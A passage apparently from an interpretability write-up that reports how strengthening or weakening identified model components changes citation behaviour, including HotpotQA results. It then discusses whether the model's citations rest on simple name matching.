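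They also adjusted the parts they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers, and weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite exactly the right documents, strengthening raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. The parts clearly influence citing, but strengthening them is far from enough to produce reliable citations when there are several documents.

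The experiment may also overstate how much name matching matters in ordinary use. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so checking for the name was enough to tell whether a document was relevant. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model answered "Kampala" and still cited the document, the name alone would have triggered the citation.
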